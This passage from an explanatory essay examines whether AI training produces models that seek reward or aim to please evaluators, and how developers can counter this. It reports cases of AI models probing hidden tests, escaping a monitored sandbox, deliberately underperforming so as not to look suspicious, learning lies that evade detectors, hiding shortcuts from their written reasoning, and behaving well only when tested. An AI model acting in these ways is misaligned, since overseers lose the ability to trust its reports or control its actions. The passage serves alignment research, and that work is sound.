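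cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. This is a serious gap. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual to pass it, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The 43 percent fits both, and only the first would look like pleasing an evaluator.

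OpenAI found that metagaming also increased during training runs more recent than o3's. METR, an independent evaluator, detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model designed some of its submissions to reveal what was in the hidden tests. This is hard to explain as a fixed habit, since the model had to represent the hidden tests to look for them.

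Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to learn its motives. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) presented the evidence in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

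The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests solved problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

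In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.

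These experiments measured what models can do when instructed, so they aren't evidence that models want to escape or to please anyone. But if a model can think through a 40-minute problem without writing anything down, it can presumably also work out what its grader rewards without writing that down. A transcript that never mentions a grader is therefore weaker evidence that the model wasn't considering one than it would have been for o3.

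### Where this leaves Turner

The o3 results count against a simple version of Turner's view that models come to value what they were doing when they earned reward. Training had rewarded the late checkpoint for finishing tasks. If it had only come to value finishing them, it should have broken its promise regardless of what it believed the grader wanted, but the rate of promise-breaking fell to 9 percent when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

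Turner could answer that a model can follow a grader's preferences without wanting reward. The model may use the grader as a guide to what counts as doing the job well. It may also be acting out what it has read about AI, which Turner gave in 2025 as one reason to take reward-seeking more seriously. The belief test was not designed to distinguish these explanations, since it counts any behavior that depends on beliefs about the grader.

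The evidence comes closer to meeting some of the three conditions in Turner's first prediction than others. The o3 run seems to meet the requirement that the preference arise through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward. Turner also requires a model to choose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70 percent of the time. The 87 percent looks high enough, but in that experiment the model had to finish the task to get the reward, so it never had to choose between them. The experiment with the stray line of data does offer that choice, since the model gives up the number it was asked for, but it is a single toy task and Turner asks for varied ones. On a wider set of tests built to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of cases.

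The belief tests didn't look for the remaining condition, interference with the reward signal. The nearest case is in Anthropic's system card for an early version of Claude Mythos. The model had accessed the correct answers without permission, and it submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That was an attempt to mislead whoever was judging the work, but a single incident is weak evidence of how often the model would do this.

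Turner's second prediction is further from being tested. Refuting it would take evidence that the preference didn't come from training on text about AI, and every model in these experiments was trained on a lot of it. The belief test depends on that training, because a model must have learned what a grader is before invented documents can change its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

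## Changing what is scored, or what the model is told, instead of the evaluator

A better evaluator would give a model like the late o3 checkpoint better preferences to follow, but the model would still be following its grader. Developers can also keep the evaluator they have and change something else. The arguments about evaluator-pleasing rely on four assumptions that are open to this:

1. The reward depends only on the model's outputs.
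2. The behavior that scores best goes against the developers' instructions.
3. Admitting a fault costs the model reward.
4. The training score alone decides which model people end up using.

### Scoring what happens inside the model

A helpful assistant and an approval-seeking one earn the same reward for the same report because the evaluator sees only the report. An evaluator that could also read the model's internal activity might score them differently. For example, developers could train a probe, a simple classifier of that activity, to detect whether it represented the rater when the shop's assistant decided what to disclose.

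Byrnes predicts scheming only from rewards that depend on externally visible things. He thinks the rewards behind people's social and moral drives are different because they depend partly on the brain reading its own internal states. That would help explain why someone can feel guilty about a theft that nobody will ever discover.

He doesn't work out exactly how his pessimistic argument would fail for such rewards, and he doesn't think they are all safe. For example, he expects that rewarding curiosity, which also depends on an internal state, would make alignment harder. His reasoning about rules seems to apply here too, since an imperfect probe would reinforce "don't deceive unless the probe will miss it" more consistently than "don't deceive".

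Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give a reason the second rule might be hard to follow. A model chooses what it writes, but it can't deliberately control how its computations look at a low level. If a probe read those computations in enough detail, the model couldn't arrange them to give a false impression.

A probe can still fail if the model has no plan to fool it, because training keeps whatever changes raise the reward, including changes that happen to stop the probe from detecting deception. Redwood Research considers probe-based rewards plausibly weak and prone to overfitting, but valuable because their mistakes differ from those of other evaluators.

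### Honesty or evasion from a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector helps decide the reward. They built about 65,000 short conversations, each with one true answer and one that contradicted information in the prompt. In one, a log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

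The researchers trained the detector on 5 percent of the conversations, using labels that stood in for expensive expert judgment. The detector then helped label the rest. These new labels simulated cheap raters who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it, with an undetected lie worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

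If the detector catches a share $t$ of all lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t$$

This beats the truth only if $t$ is below one third. At 70 percent, the average lie earns −0.1. But when Cundy and Gleave used reinforcement learning, the model lied in more than 85 percent of its answers once the detection rate fell below roughly 70 to 75 percent. It had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector misses. These are the results of three of their training runs:

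| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

Learning from fixed pairs was safer, probably because the model never got to try several answers of its own and learn which scored well. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, which was already fairly honest, also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty pushed lying toward zero, but about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak. At the weakest setting, they all followed one template beginning "Initial reports suggest". A fixed habit of phrasing is enough to produce that, so the result doesn't show that the model had any concept of a detector.

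A more accurate reward model generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. When the detector was good, the ordinary reward model seems not to have learned from the few undetected lies in its data, which partly explains why the policy stayed honest. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer such examples, so a detection rate that was high enough to keep this policy honest may be too low for larger models.

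But the experiment doesn't test Byrnes's hope. The detector read the original model's internal activity as it processed answers it hadn't written, and the researchers used the detector only for labeling. So the reward for the model being trained still depended entirely on its text. That model could evade the detector by choosing different words, which Mallen and Shlegeris think a model couldn't do against a probe of its own computations.

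### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can also score the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This is closer to scoring an output, because the reasoning is also text the model generates.

Google did so by accident in a small training run, not part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which somebody relying on the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

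In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Training would discourage the penalized words whether or not the model knew about the penalty, so the result isn't evidence that the model concealed anything on purpose. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

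Even developers who want to avoid this have to take care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of written reasoning to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

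### Permitting the behavior that scores well

In the thousand-program example with the good evaluator, an assistant that disclosed every flaw earned 950 points and the selective hider earned 953. The developers could close this gap without changing the evaluator. During training, they could tell the assistant to write whichever report will score best, and that it may leave out flaws in this exercise. An assistant that follows instructions would then leave out the six flaws that the evaluator misses and earn 953. After training, the developers would go back to asking for every flaw.

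This is inoculation prompting, which removes the conflict between the reward and the developers' instructions, so a model no longer has to disobey to score well. A reward-seeker also earns 953, however, so the reward doesn't select against it. Which of the two motives training strengthens then depends on factors such as their starting frequencies, as it does when the evaluator makes no mistakes.

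Two groups published the technique under the same name in October 2025. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate it with training answers that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts say the model always speaks Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once that statement is removed. They favor the explanation that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

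A simple case shows how large this effect could be. When a model learns by imitating examples, the push on the log-odds of a trait is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the chance that the model would show the trait anyway. If the assistant would hide a flaw 5 percent of the time without the instruction and 95 percent of the time with it, the instruction makes the push 19 times smaller. In reinforcement learning, the average push is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is the same at 5 and 95 percent, so the benefit has to come from the model learning to hide flaws only when somebody permits it.

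Wichers and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the effect with a model of roughly this form:

$$\text{change in the trait without the prompt}\;\approx\; k\,(T_{\text{trained}}-T_{\text{prompted}})$$

Here $T_{\text{trained}}$ is how strongly the training favors the trait, $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is how strongly the model already shows it under the training prompt, and $k$ is how much of the training's effect carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose $T_{\text{trained}}$ is 0.8 for brevity. The gap $T_{\text{trained}} - T_{\text{prompted}}$ is 0.5 if a neutral prompt produces 0.3, but only 0.05 if a prompt that asks for brevity produces 0.75. A prompt that produced 0.9 would make the gap negative, and training would leave the model less brief than before.

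They tested this on 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for evaluation, and the training favored answers that were both playful and brief. Asking the model for brevity during training made it almost as playful as ordinary training did, but it gained almost none of the brevity. In one case, too strong a prompt reversed the effect, as the formula predicts. Playfulness and brevity are much easier to separate than programming skill and a willingness to cheat.

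Anthropic researchers tried the technique in 2025 on programming environments from the company's training. They first taught a model about possible cheats through documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning. Once the model began to cheat, it did worse on all six tests for misalignment, including tests unrelated to programming. A penalty for cheating prevented this, but developers can penalize only the cheating they detect. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misalignment was 75 to 90 percent lower than without that instruction.

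This is the strongest result for inoculation prompting, because the evaluator still made all the same mistakes and the model still exploited them. But the tests measured broad misbehavior and weren't designed to distinguish a model that follows its instructions from one that pursues reward.

### Where permission stops helping

An inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted trait and show it only in some contexts. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express malicious views on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues did this training with a prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, the model behaved well with no prompt or with an ordinary one about being helpful and honest. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the malice back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" brought it back to some degree.

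The last of these is the most worrying, because a customer could easily write it. The shop's assistant, which normally discloses its flaws, would start hiding them when somebody mentions sales reports. Tests with ordinary prompts could miss this.

Permitting misbehavior is also impractical while a model is doing real work, because the shop can't tell its assistant that hiding flaws is fine and then rely on its reports. In 2025, ariana_azarbal and colleagues proposed a way around this called recontextualization, which reverses the change of prompts in their experiment with perfect labels. The model first answers under an instruction that discourages misbehavior. Developers then swap in an instruction that permits it, and train the model as though it had answered that one. The researchers report that this reduced several learned faults, including writing special cases to pass incorrect tests,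 lying to users and flattery. Redwood Research expects it to work less well than ordinary inoculation, because the model trains on answers it gave under a different prompt.

Redwood Research also worries that inoculation could encourage scheming. The technique trains a model to do whatever is rewarded while keeping its other motives intact, which is also how a schemer gets through training. Developers use it to protect a motive they like, but a model with a different long-term goal could protect that goal in the same way. As a partial safeguard, Redwood suggests including some training without the permission, on the tasks where developers trust the evaluator most. Developers would then depend less on the model generalizing correctly from prompts with the permission to prompts without it.

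A more unusual proposal from Redwood Research is to make a model's interest in reward harmless, since faulty rewards may produce some. Before reinforcement learning, developers would train the model on documents describing a mild wish for high scores, which they could easily satisfy once the model is in use. If training then strengthened this wish instead of a worse motive, developers could promise the model full marks and let its other motives decide what it does. Redwood acknowledges that training on so much text about reward might make the model look for more ways to cheat, and that a model whose wish is satisfied might stop using abilities it learned in pursuit of reward.

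### Rewarding an honest report separately

The shop's assistant scores 0.5 for disclosing a flaw and 1 for hiding one that the evaluator misses. Raising the score for disclosure would reduce the incentive to hide flaws, but it would also weaken the incentive to write correct programs. Developers can avoid this trade-off by asking the assistant afterwards for a full account of anything it did wrong. A judge scores that account only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the score for the program and its report.

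Suppose an honest account earns 1 if the judge believes it and a false denial also earns 1 if the judge believes it. Let $a$ be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and $d$ the chance that it accepts a false denial. Admitting the flaw earns more whenever

$$a>d$$

This condition is much easier to meet than the one in the original task. If the admission is "The total leaves out sales made after midnight", the judge knows exactly what to check, so $a$ can be close to 1 even if the judge would rarely have found the flaw alone. Suppose a judge misses 90 percent of flaws but confirms 99 percent of true admissions. In the original report, hiding a flaw earns 0.9 on average and disclosing it earns 0.5. In the separate account, denying the flaw earns 0.9 and admitting it earns 0.99, so the same judge rewards honesty there without getting better at finding flaws.

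OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and published the results in December 2025, calling the separate accounts "confessions". On tests meant to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. The share of faults that went unconfessed is higher, because the 4.4 percent is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have left 22 percent of its faults unconfessed. OpenAI also found that training made the confessions only modestly more honest, which means much of the honesty was there before training.

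Confessing gives developers a second document to read before they rely on the assistant's original report. It doesn't stop the assistant from hiding flaws in that report, which is scored as before. The arrangement also works only while the two scores stay separate. If developers lowered the score of a program whenever the assistant confessed to flaws in it, confessing would again reduce the assistant's reward.

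The judge of the confession is another evaluator that a model can aim to please. If the judge gives credit for admissions without checking them, the model may invent faults, much as Rosu and Wang's auditor manufactured alarming findings. If a fault is too subtle for the judge to confirm even once the model describes it, $a$ falls and the model may do better by denying the fault. Redwood Research makes the same point about using one copy of a model to monitor another. A monitor that cares only about its own reward has no reason to protect the copy it is watching, but it also has no reason to report an attack if it doesn't expect anyone to recognize the report as correct.

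Separate rewards therefore use reward-seeking without removing it. A model that wants high scores has a reason to confess, as does one that wants to be honest, but a model that mainly wants developers to keep using it still has a reason not to.

### Keeping some tests out of training

Selection continues after training, because developers usually train several versions of a model, test them and release the one they like best. If some of those tests never affect the reward, they can expose behavior that training rewarded by mistake. The shop could keep one careful accountant out of training and ask them to check a sample of each finished assistant's work. The selective hider would do badly on this check even though it did well with the training evaluator.

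Such a test can count against reward-seekers, which no training score can do. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, pursuing reward no longer gives a motive the best chance of influencing the released model, because developers may discard a model that scored perfectly. They can base that decision on many kinds of evidence, including the model's behavior when given staged opportunities to misbehave, its written reasoning, audits by other AI models and their own impressions of working with it. After inoculation prompting, they can also withdraw the permission to cheat and see whether the model still cheats.

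Another kind of evidence comes from what Redwood Research calls an honest test. Developers put a copy of the model in an isolated environment, truthfully offer it control over its own weights and training there, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that pursues only immediate reward should be inclined to do so, as with the earlier offer of full marks for sabotage. But the test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model that has been through many staged tests has good reason not to. Redwood Research suggests that developers build a reputation for telling their models the truth.

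An example with invented numbers shows how selection can work. Suppose 20 percent of the models that training produces want to help, 75 percent want reward and 5 percent want to be deployed. The models that want to help always pass the accountant's test. So do the models that want to be deployed, because they behave well whenever failing might prevent their deployment. The models that want reward pass 10 percent of the time.

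| What the model wants | Before testing | After one test | After two independent tests | After one test that developers have tuned training to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help | 20% | 62% | 78% | 29% |
| Reward | 75% | 23% | 3% | 64% |
| To be deployed | 5% | 15% | 19% | 7% |

The tests are worth having, since two of them raise the chance of a helpful model from 20 to 78 percent. But deployment-seekers are also nearly four times as common among the models that pass as they were before testing, and more tests of this kind would not change the ratio of four helpful models to each deployment-seeker.

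The last column shows what happens when developers use the test to guide training rather than only to reject models. Each time a model fails, they adjust the training data or the rewards and try again, keeping whatever changes improve the result. The test then shapes the model even though it never produces a reward. Suppose this raises the pass rate of reward-seekers from 10 to 60 percent without changing their goals. Passing would then be very weak evidence that a model aims to help, and fewer than a third of the models that pass would have that aim.

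Rejecting a model and training another from scratch doesn't cause this problem by itself, as long as the new model is no better at passing the test for the wrong reasons. But if training keeps producing reward-seekers, an uncorrupted test will keep failing them. Redwood Research points out that this puts developers under pressure, because they must then release a model they know to be misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors.

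Models can also learn to recognize tests. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioral alignment tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think developers may have caused some of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by training on material that closely resembled their evaluations. Without planning anything, the model could have acquired a habit of behaving well in situations that look like tests, just as the lie-detector experiment produced a habit of phrasing lies in a particular way.

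Lie detectors may be more useful here than in training. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, many of the deceptive answers that got past the detector still scored as more suspicious than true answers. A stricter threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. They recommend keeping additional monitors out of the labeling process to check whether a model has adapted to the ones used in it. Redwood Research adds that keeping tests out of the reward isn't enough, and that developers also need to find out why a training change improved the results before trusting the improvement.
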